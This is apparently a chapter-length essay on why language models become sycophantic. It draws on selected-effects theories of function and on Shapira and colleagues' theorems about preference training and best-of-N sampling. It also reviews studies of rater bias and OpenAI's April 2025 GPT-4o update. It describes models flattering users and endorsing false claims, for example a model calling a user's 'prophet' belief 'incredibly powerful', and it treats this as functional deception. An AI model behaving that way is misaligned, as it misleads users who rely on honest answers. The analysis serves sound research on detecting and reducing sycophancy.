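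The extra 16 is agreement beyond what he has reason to believe, and he adds it because he gains from it. This makes it motivated flattery, although the boss never asked for it and would be better informed without it. Prendergast argues that the pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to make people work, and that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Prendergast also expects such firms to centralize decisions more than they otherwise would.

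Both accounts explain how a boss who does not want yes-men can end up surrounded by them. In Prendergast's model, the worker deliberately shades his reports because his pay depends on them, and he would stop if it no longer did. In the council with vacancies, by contrast, no adviser needs to have noticed that praise is safer.

### Which observations would tell them apart

With turnover records and minutes of what each adviser said, a historian could calculate both terms of Price's equation. If replacement caused the increase in flattery, each adviser's rate of praise should stay level through his career, and critics should have shorter careers. If incentives caused it, the same men should become more agreeable once their pay or promotion depends on the ruler's opinion, even in years when nobody leaves.

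The historian has to follow individuals, because comparing veterans with newcomers would mislead him. In the example, 30 per cent of each year's recruits are agreeable, but about 76 per cent of those still serving five years later are. The share rises because most of the candid men have gone, though it would look as if men learn to flatter with experience. Age has also complicated research in organizational ecology. Hannan recounts that many studies found organizations less likely to fail as they aged, until he and two colleagues showed in 1994 that the pattern reversed once they controlled for size.

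A change of boss is also informative, but only if the new boss rewards something different. If she merely holds different opinions, agreeable and calculating advisers will both come to agree with her. Suppose instead that she wants criticism, keeps 90 per cent of the candid advisers and 60 per cent of the agreeable ones, and hires from the same pool as before. If nobody changes his behaviour, the number who praise falls from 63 to about 47 after a year, 35 after two and 27 after three. A much faster drop, with little turnover, would be strong evidence that replacement isn't the whole explanation.

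Behaviour in private is harder to interpret. An adviser who praises the war in council and secretly bets against it does not believe his own praise. That fits Prendergast's worker, who knows that his honest estimate is 104. But an agreeable man who praises plans only to avoid quarrels might do the same, since a secret bet cannot start one. Asking his wife what he says at home would not help much, since he may well agree with her too. Guaranteeing him his post for life, in the manner of Ward and colleagues' test, and then listening to him in council would reveal more, because a man who dislikes quarrels would still have a reason to agree with the ruler there.

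## Functions without purposes: what selected agreement is for

Praising the ruler's plans can keep an adviser in his post until the ruler guarantees it. If he continues to praise them after that, he isn't doing so to keep the post. Biologists similarly say that the heart beats in order to pump blood, though it has no intentions. The most widely accepted philosophical account of such statements relies on selection, and on that account agreement can have a function that nobody intended.

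### What the heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping is its function, but it is hard to explain why without appealing to a designer. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an answer the philosopher Larry Wright gave in the 1970s. He proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a sound.

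This formula is too broad. Suppose a man grips a pole and an electric current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and he is still gripping because it does, so by Wright's formula the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. The formula also does not obviously allow for malfunction, because a heart that cannot pump fails the first condition.

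Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided these problems by building selection into the definition. In Neander's version for physiology, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. The man's grip has no such history, but a failing heart descends from hearts that pumped, so pumping is still its function. A trait's selected function is therefore the past effect that explains why the trait persisted or spread.

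The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a related distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. There was selection of thumping hearts because every heart that pumps also thumps, but there was selection only for pumping. Similarly, if a ruler dismisses advisers who disagree with him, and the agreeable ones happen to dress well, he will end up with a well-dressed council even though clothes did not affect who stayed.

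A trait's function can also change. The ancestors of penguins had forelimbs for flying, but a penguin's flippers are not for flight. Some versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection, including selection that maintains an existing trait by removing the alternatives.

In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) object that the theory makes William Harvey's discovery of the heart's function look like luck, because he lived two centuries before Darwin and knew nothing of natural selection. This is unconvincing, because Harvey could recognise a function without knowing what makes it one, just as people could recognise water before they knew its chemistry. Their other objection is stronger and resembles Penrose's about firms. They describe selection as a passive filter that can only keep or block traits that already work, while the organism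 itself does the work. A selected function therefore does not explain what drives a trait now.

### Signals that can be wrong

Some philosophers use selected functions to explain meaning, including how a mental state can be wrong. This approach is called teleosemantics. For example, you might see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If your brain state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "cat or crumpled paper", and you would have made no mistake. Teleosemantics can count this as an error because a state that has a function can fail to perform it.

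On Millikan's version, a signal's meaning depends on what had to be true for its receivers to benefit from responding. When a beaver splashes its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was near, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes a similar point about prey, which may often react to predators that are not there because a false alarm does much less harm than missing a real predator.

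The same approach can define deception without intent. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* eat males of another genus, *Photinus*. When a *Photinus* male flashes in search of a mate, the predator answers with the flash of a female of his own species, and he flies to her. The flash means a mate to him because answering such flashes led his ancestors to mates. She needs no idea of what he believes to catch him. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts this as deception in *Signals* (2010). Roughly, he holds that a signal is deceptive if it systematically misinforms the receiver and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

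This definition is too wide, because Skyrms says a signal misinforms if it raises the probability of anything false. Suppose an animal might face any of four equally likely predators, and an honest call narrows them down to two. The call raises the probability of the wrong one from a quarter to a half, so it counts as misinforming. If the caller also gains from being vague and the listener loses, the call counts as deceptive, even though it ruled out only predators that were absent.

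Artiga and Paternotte, in *Deception: a functional account* (2018), require instead that the signal have the function of causing a misinformed state. This excludes the vague call unless such calls persisted because they misled listeners. It still includes orchids that attract male wasps by resembling females, so anyone who thinks deception requires an intention to mislead will find this definition too broad as well. Calling the orchid's mimicry "functional deception" avoids a dispute over the word "deception".

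By this stricter definition, only some sycophancy would be functional deception. Praise for a bad essay may win approval because the author believes it, in which case the false belief is part of how the praise succeeds. But suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees. He already held the false belief, and agreement would have pleased him just as much if he had been right. The falsehood here is more like a side effect, as the sound of the heart is a side effect of pumping blood.

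### Functions without copying

Millikan and Neander tie functions to things that reproduce or get copied. This is awkward for a council, since advisers do not have offspring who inherit their posts. Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops this requirement and argues that a trait also has a function if it helped its bearer last longer than rivals with a different trait.

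Garson's main example comes from the brain. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye, and over the next few months most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept their neurons that respond to both. Connections from the working eye must have driven out the others. The surviving connections did not reproduce, but they survived because they carried visual information, and he concludes that carrying it is their function. He argues that the selection theory was attractive because it separates functions from accidents, explains why traits exist and allows for malfunction, and that retention without copying does all of this equally well.

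An obvious objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson replies that selection takes place only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of survival, whereas rocks scattered on a beach erode independently. Rocks in a pile do grind against each other, so he adds that members of a population typically affect many others, not just their neighbours. In a pyramid of ten rocks, he counts 18 pairs in contact out of a possible 45, a ratio of 0.4, so the pile only weakly qualifies as a population. By contrast, when several nerve endings compete for the same muscle fibre, each affects all the others because only one can succeed.

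This restriction gives an odd result for the ruler who dismissed half of his critics each year. He judged each adviser separately, so dismissing one did not affect another's chances. By Garson's test, his advisers were therefore like rocks on a beach, and their praise had no function. If he had kept only the 60 men he liked best out of 100, the advisers would have been competing, and their praise would have had a function. Yet praise explains equally well in both cases which advisers survived. The restriction does exclude the rocks, but it makes function depend on competition for places, which seems separate from why a trait persisted.

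### Does training give a model functions?

A language model's possible responses to a prompt compete with each other because their probabilities add up to 1, so when training makes one response more likely, the others together become less likely. Preference training also resembles trial-and-error learning, which Garson accepts as a source of functions. An animal tries several behaviours more or less at random, one of them brings food, and the animal repeats it more often. Similarly, if agreeing responses score well because people like them, the tendency to agree can acquire the function of pleasing people.

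Other stages of training fit this account less well. Garson notes that an animal can also learn by imitating another, without anything like selection. Training on examples of ideal responses looks more like this. If a model learned to agree by imitating polite text, its agreement would not yet have the function of pleasing raters. Preference training could add that function later by keeping or strengthening agreement because raters preferred it, much as flippers acquired a new function. Whether it did so is an empirical question.

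Another difficulty is that Garson's theory covers only biological functions, and a language model is an artefact. We usually take an artefact's function from its designer, so a trackpad is for moving the cursor. By this standard, an assistant is for helping people, and sycophancy is a fault in it. But an artefact can also have functions that come from selection, and these can conflict with the designer's. OpenAI regarded the flattery of its updated GPT-4o as a fault, but if users' clicks had rewarded that flattery, the model was also doing what it had been selected for.

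Philosophers have discussed the functions of language models mainly to find out whether the models' words mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from the ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so. Developers usually tell raters to prefer truthful answers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference training gives the model the ultimate function of stating facts, and that a false statement is a failure to perform it. They are less sure that training is the right kind of selection, but suggest that learning may be enough. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident that training is the right kind of selection. Yet one of the initial reasons they give for doubting that models represent the world is that developers train models "to tell people what they want to hear".

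That remark points to a weakness in Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. Training responds to the rankings raters gave, not the instructions they were given. If a rater cannot check a fact and prefers the answer he already believed, the instruction to reward truth has no effect on his ranking. "You're right" could therefore have the function of stating a fact on subjects where raters checked the answers, and of pleasing them where they did not.

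In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that training on human feedback is too marginal to give a model's words meaning. Most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict text, and he argues that a model could learn this just as well from an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of how all of a model's words get their meaning. It has less force against a claim about agreement, because even a brief stage of training can favour one habit over another. The habit could also have the function of pleasing raters even if none of the model's words meant anything.

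### To please, to match or to help?

Even if training did favour agreement, the function of that agreement might be to help the user, match his stated view, please the rater or earn a high score from the reward model, which usually stands in for the rater.

Philosophers illustrate this problem with the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving and mostly catches flies. Jerry Fodor argued that if flies and small, dark, moving things always go together in the frog's habitat, selection cannot determine which of them the frog's eye is for detecting. The usual reply is to ask which property made the difference to selection, as we did with the heart's pumping and its sound.

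Suppose users ask yes-or-no questions, say what they think the answer is, and are right 80 per cent of the time. Raters know the answers and give 1 point for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Agreeing with the user earns 0.8 points on average, and disagreeing earns 0.2. A model that cannot tell which users are right will learn to agree, even though the raters rewarded only correctness. In Sober's terms, selection for correctness resulted in selection of agreement.

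Looking only at users who were wrong would show this. Under the scheme just described, agreeing with them earns nothing and disagreeing earns a full point. If agreement still scored higher, training must have favoured it for something other than correctness.

A second kind of indeterminacy is harder to remove. Neander imagines a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier. All these effects helped the gene spread, so they all seem to belong to its function. Agreement has a similar chain of effects. The response matches the user's view, the match pleases the rater, the rater prefers the response, and the reward model learns to score such responses highly.

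Neander and Millikan would stop at different points in such a chain. Neander holds that selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity a system never had. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrition, so she takes the frog's visual state to represent something small, dark and moving. Millikan takes it to represent food, because the frog's ancestors benefited only when they snapped at food. Applied to a model, Neander's approach would emphasise what the user wrote in the prompt, because the model responds before the rater is pleased. Millikan's would emphasise the approval. The two descriptions are compatible if one concerns what the model responds to and the other what it achieves by responding. Matching the user's view was a means to approval, not the reverse.

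It may still be unclear whether raters approved of the match itself or of something that usually accompanied it, such as a warm tone. The table lists comparisons that would help separate these possibilities. The evidence has to come from scores given during training, because a selected function depends on what happened then.

| Candidate function | Pattern in the training scores that would support it |
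|---|---|
| Giving correct help | Agreement scores higher only when the user is right |
| Matching the stated view | Agreement scores higher even when the user is wrong and the rater would welcome a correction |
| Pleasing the rater | Agreement scores higher when the user is wrong, but only if the rater likes it |
| Earning a high score | Agreement scores higher even where the raters themselves do not prefer it |

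What selected agreement is for may vary with the kind of prompt and with who does the rating. A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging agreement with his own views. A paid rater reads someone else's conversation and may share none of the user's views. Agreement with the user will please him only if he likes the courtesy or holds the same opinion.

Experiments on the finished model can help with Neander's side of the question, what the model responds to. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program that read the model's internal activations could tell whether each square was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Researchers can then edit the activations that seem to represent a square and see whether the model's moves change accordingly. In a sycophantic model, the same method could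 show whether agreement depends on the user's stated view or on some cue to what would please him. It would not show which of the two the training had rewarded.

### A model with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles creating an exact physical copy of him, now known as Swampman. Swampman talks and behaves as Davidson would but has no evolutionary or personal history. On the selected-effects account his heart has no function, and according to teleosemantics his thoughts are not about anything. Many people find the second result hard to believe.

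Suppose a faulty disk fills by chance with numbers identical to the weights of a trained assistant. The accidental model would respond to every prompt as the trained one does, so it would agree with users just as often. But nobody's approval helped produce its weights, so its agreement would have no selected function. An ordinary copy of the trained model is a different case, because it inherits the original's history.

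Fred Dretske tried to make such results easier to accept by imagining a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a copy of his old Tercel, except that the needle on the "gas gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Dretske says the gauge is not failing to do anything, because nothing designed it to measure fuel, though we are tempted to call it broken. Other defenders of the theory compare functions to water. A liquid that looked like water but had a different chemistry would not be water, and likewise a trait without the right history would not have a function, however much it seemed to.

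This is persuasive for functions. The accidental model tends to agree by chance, and we lose nothing by denying that its agreement has a function. The agreement could acquire one later if people began to rate the model's responses and further training favoured agreement because they liked it.

The same move is much less plausible for motives. The accidental model matches the trained one at all three grades of functional equivalence because its inner causes are the same. If experimenters found a state in the trained model that represented approval and drove its agreement, they would get the same results from the accidental model. A strict teleosemanticist would have to say that only the trained model could want approval, although no experiment on the two could tell them apart. It is more natural to say that a motive depends on what a system's states do now. Functional equivalence of any grade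 also depends on present behaviour and causes, so a shared history of selection is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Agreeing in order to please

If approval did favour agreement during training, then a model agrees in order to please in the same sense that a heart beats in order to pump. This explains why the tendency to agree persisted. It also allows for failure, since agreement that annoys a user who wanted a frank opinion has not performed its function. But it is not evidence about the model's motives, because a heart can have a function without having motives.

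Having a function is not enough to have a goal, even on David Papineau's teleosemantic theory. Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect selection favoured it for producing, but this explains only what an existing desire is for. A heartbeat also has effects that selection favoured, and the theory does not imply that a heartbeat is a desire.

Even when a creature has a desire, the object of that desire may not be the selected effect. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this plausible. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation allows some of them to see red. They enjoy the sight so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spreads because the climbers survive by staying away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. But Pietroski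 thinks the kimu want to see red. They may never have come across a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run to join them.

Millikan disagrees, and accepts that on her theory the kimu's brain state represents "fewer snorf this way". Carolyn Price defends this reading by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at flowers. Even if it is, that does not explain why a kimu would run towards the flag.

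A model trained on approval could be in a similar position. Its agreement might be a habit with no aim, or it might aim at approval or at something that usually went with approval in training, such as a conversation without friction. Agreement could have the same selected function in all three cases, just as praise has kept both the agreeable adviser and the ambitious one in their posts. The equivalent of the red flag would be a prompt where avoiding friction loses the user's approval, for instance because the user has asked for an argument and will be disappointed not to get one.

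## How approval selects agreement in a language model

Agreement can have the function of pleasing people only if approval favoured it during training. Shapira and colleagues give the most exact account of when this happens. They prove that preference training makes a model agree with false claims more often when agreeing responses receive more reward than corrections, and they trace the extra reward to the people who compared the responses.

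### Training as reweighting

Developers who use preference training want a model's responses to score highly. They also want the model to stay fairly close to the one they started with, because a reward model's scores are a poor guide to text unlike anything it learned from. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the original ones. (The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.)

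If a developer could set the probability of every response to a prompt directly, the best compromise between reward and penalty would be:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and π(y | x) is the same probability for the trained model. The score is r(x, y), and β is the optimization pressure. The higher β is, the less the penalty counts. Z(x) is the average of e^(β × r) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each response's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results.

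Shapira and colleagues call the starting model the "base policy", but it need not be a base model in the strict sense. In practice it has usually already been trained on examples.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time. Every agreeing response scores 1.0, every correction scores 0.5, and the pressure is 2. An agreeing response has a weight of e², or 7.39, and a correction e¹, or 2.72. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 for agreement and 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90 for correction. Agreement's share of the total is 2.22/4.12, so the trained model agrees about 54 per cent of the time.

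Theorem 1 covers the general case, in which scores vary from one response to the next. Let *A* be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The change in the rate of agreement is:

Cov(A, e^(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's responses, so agreement rises exactly when it is positively correlated with weight among those responses. (This is the selection term of Price's equation, with the weight as fitness.) In the example, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72), or 0.98. Dividing by 4.12 gives the increase of 24 percentage points.

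The theorem holds for any measurable property of a response, not just agreement, so the same training may also be making responses longer or warmer.

### Why a confident model changes little

If the starting model agrees with the user 1 per cent of the time, and the scores and the pressure stay the same, agreement gets 0.01 × 7.39 = 0.07 and correction gets 0.99 × 2.72 = 2.69. The trained model therefore agrees only about 2.7 per cent of the time.

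The difference arises because the covariance contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting rate of agreement. This factor is 0.21 for the model that starts at 30 per cent and about 0.01 for the one that starts at 1 per cent. Selection requires variation, so a ruler whose advisers are all candid cannot get flatterers by dismissing some of them. For the same reason, a model that already agrees 99 per cent of the time can hardly agree any more often.

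Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is almost immune if it is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user thinks. A model might say "Canberra" every time someone simply asks for the capital of Australia, but still agree 30 per cent of the time with a user who says "Sydney". The formula uses the 30 per cent figure.

Confidence also protects a model only when the pressure is moderate. If all agreeing responses get one score and all corrections get another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), regardless of the starting odds. The table shows the result for a gap of 0.5.

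| Agreement before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 11% | 60% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 58% | 94% |
| 30% | 41% | 54% | 84% | 98% |

### Average scores, extreme scores and best-of-N

When the pressure is weak, the weight e^(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, so only average scores matter. Agreement then rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues use this mean-gap condition to analyse raters' preferences, because the exact condition can depend on a few extreme scores and is harder to work with. In the example, a pressure of 0.1 would raise agreement by about 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.5, or one percentage point.

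Under strong pressure, a few exceptional responses can outweigh the average. Suppose that agreeing responses all score 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, which is beautifully explained, scores 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak pressure favours agreement. At a pressure of 0.5, agreement rises from 30 to 34 per cent. At a pressure of 2, the beautifully explained corrections get so much weight that agreement falls to 7 per cent. Strong pressure can also favour agreement, if a few of the agreeing responses are unusually charming.

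Developers can also apply selection pressure without training the model. In best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* responses and the user sees only the one that scores highest. Shapira and colleagues show that this changes the rate of agreement by *N* × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where *U* is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. In the example with Sydney, every agreeing response scores higher than every correction, so the user sees a correction only if all *N* responses are corrections. He sees agreement 51 per cent of the time with two responses and 76 per cent with four.

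Best-of-N depends only on how responses rank, so the user would see agreement just as often if it scored 0.51 instead of 1.0. With the lower score, training at a pressure of 2 would hardly change how often the model agrees. Best-of-N is also the closest thing in a language model to a ruler choosing among advisers, because the model itself does not change.

### How raters' preferences become rewards

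Training a reward model usually assumes that the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends on the difference between the responses' scores. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−difference)). A difference of 0.5 gives a probability of 62 per cent, so the agreement in the example requires only that raters choose the agreeing response 62 times in 100.

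Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups' average scores. Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias by taking the log-odds that they prefer the agreeing response in each such pair, then averaging over all the pairs. Theorem 4 applies when raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, or another in the same family, and the reward model uses the one that fits. Agreeing responses then have the higher average score exactly when the measured bias is positive.

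Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and the reward model can still give it a lower average score than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is so gushing that it loses 99 per cent of the time. Agreement still wins 54 per cent of the comparisons. However, its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so its average score is lower. This lower average makes little practical difference once the pressure is strong. At a pressure of 1, the gushing responses have almost disappeared, the ordinary agreeing ones have become more common, and a model that initially agreed 30 per cent of the time now agrees about 37 per cent of the time.

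Real raters are unlikely to fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They may prefer a first answer to a second and the second to a third, yet not prefer the first to the third. Theorem 5 shows that a bias towards agreement still produces a reward for agreement if the bias is large compared with the error of fit. For example, if the true and fitted probabilities all lie between 10 and 90 per cent and differ by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap is at least the raters' bias minus 0.22.

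Both theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. A real reward model learns from a limited sample, so it could also score agreement higher where the raters do not favour it.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might be biased toward agreement. A rater may find agreement kinder or more supportive even if he does not share the user's belief, or he may share the belief and prefer the response that agrees with him. If the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They present this as a conjecture and do not test it.

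### How biased are the raters?

The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for instance, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when users challenged its answers. They then looked for a cause in hh-rlhf, a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected.

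"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice from the labels. It was right 71.3 per cent of the time on pairs it had not seen, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Any single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

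A small preference for agreement has a larger effect as pressure increases. If agreement wins 56 per cent of otherwise equal comparisons, six points more than an even split, the reward gap is 0.24. A model that starts at 30 per cent agreement then reaches 41 per cent at a pressure of 2 and 83 per cent at a pressure of 10.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive agreeing response above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The test was severe, because each agreeing response was the highest-scoring of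 4,096 attempts and the workers had no access to the internet. The results suggest that raters endorse false claims partly because they cannot tell that the claims are false, which is a different problem from liking agreement.

Newer evidence suggests that the bias is weaker and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons between pairs of responses. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In hh-rlhf, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five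 countries. In all three sets, the most common result was a tie, with both responses agreeing equally with the user.

Much of that margin came from cases where the user was right. On valid factual claims it was over 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and it is reasonable for raters to prefer a model that accepts a true statement. Invalid claims about morals and personal relationships are more informative. On these, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The large margin in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement most. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and models, so the comparison does not establish that the conjecture is correct.

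These results weaken the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it, but they don't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement with users who are right may still teach a model to agree in general. The theorems depend on how the reward model scores agreement with false claims, and it could score this wrongly even if every rater had judged well.

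### Do the scores predict what models do?

Shapira and colleagues measured these scores directly. They took questions from general-knowledge tests, mainly TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from a user. In one typical prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and says he thinks it can but is not sure. In others, he challenges a correct answer the model has already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging in size from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

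Agreement had a higher average score than correction on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, including the largest, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correction scored higher on most prompts, and the theory predicts that training would make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is uncertain for two reasons. First, the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different opinions. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the supportive responses may have scored well for sounding encouraging, and they did not control for length or tone. Second, some prompts are poor tests of sycophancy. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief. In another template, the user suggests the correct answer. Agreement should score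 higher on those prompts, so any that were counted would inflate the figure.

The next experiment tested whether the scores predict behaviour. The researchers divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then applied best-of-*N* sampling to a version of Llama 3 that had been trained on examples. As *N* grew, the model agreed more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on the others.

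Choosing responses by a reward model's scores favours agreement only if the scores favour it among the responses the model actually writes. The earlier measurement used responses that other models had been instructed to write. This experiment shows that the scores also favour agreement among responses written without any instruction to agree. The same Llama model was also more sycophantic after preference training than before it, though this is a single pair of models.

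The theory also helps to explain an awkward result from Sharma and colleagues. They measured how often a model repeats a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced this form of sycophancy in an earlier Claude model, but it increased during Claude 2's own preference training. The covariance depends on what the starting model tends to say and on the prompts, as well as on the reward model. The same reward model can therefore push two models in opposite directions. (Claude 2 was already sycophantic when preference training began, so the reward model cannot be the only cause.)

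A training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes closer to varying the reward alone. They trained a small Llama model repeatedly, using another language model instead of human raters to judge its responses. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they used one set of marking instructions that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The instructions emphasising social harmony, for example, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

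After 1,000 steps of training, the models whose judges emphasised the value agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for the others. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000, as expected if pressure amplifies a bias in the reward. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The effect is real but small, given that some judges had explicit instructions to reward agreement with falsehoods.

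### Removing the reward for agreement

If agreement earns too much, a developer can subtract something from its score. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest deduction that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. In Theorem 6 the deduction for each agreeing response to a false claim is:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

Here *m₁* is the average weight of the starting model's agreeing responses and *m₀* is the average weight of its corrections. If the result is negative, training would reduce agreement without a deduction, so none is made. In the example with Sydney, λ is ½ × ln(7.39/2.72), or 0.5. After this deduction, agreement and correction have the same score, and the trained model agrees 30 per cent of the time, as it did before training.

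This model is closer to what training would have produced without the deduction than any other model that agrees with the false claim no more often than the starting model. Every correction keeps its score, so the model still learns to prefer a clear correction to a muddled one. Every agreeing response loses the same amount, so the ranking among those responses does not change either.

The correction stops training from increasing sycophancy, but the initial 30 per cent remains, and the raters are as biased as before. A developer would need a larger deduction or a better starting model to get below 30 per cent.

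The deduction is also difficult to apply, because the developer has to know which prompts contain a false claim and which responses endorse it. People often imply their beliefs, and a response can endorse a belief through what it includes and leaves out. Training might also produce forms of agreement that the detector misses. A separate deduction for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single one for all false claims. This holds only the average rate of agreement steady, and the rate could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Papadatos and Freedman had already found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal deduction preserves more of what training teaches than a cruder one would.

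### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic is the best-documented case of approval shaping a deployed assistant. In *Lecture 9* of a course on preference training, Lambert gives the example of a user who told the updated model that he felt he was both "god" and a "prophet". The model called this "incredibly powerful".

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal.

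The reweighting formula shows how this can happen without a fault in any one signal. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with a false claim 0.5 below correction, and users' clicks score it 1.0 above. With weights of 80 and 20 per cent, the overall gap is −0.2. With weights of 60 and 40 per cent, it is +0.1. At a pressure of 2, a model that begins at 30 per cent agreement falls to 22 per cent under the first mixture and rises to 34 per cent under the second. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.)

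OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the company's standard test sets, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone, but none named sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because the users who had tried it responded favourably.

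Users' approval favoured agreement twice, first as a reward during training and then as a reason to release the new version instead of keeping the old one. The release decision resembles best-of-N sampling with two whole models in place of two responses. Testing whether users like a model can't detect excessive agreement, because the agreement makes users like the model more.

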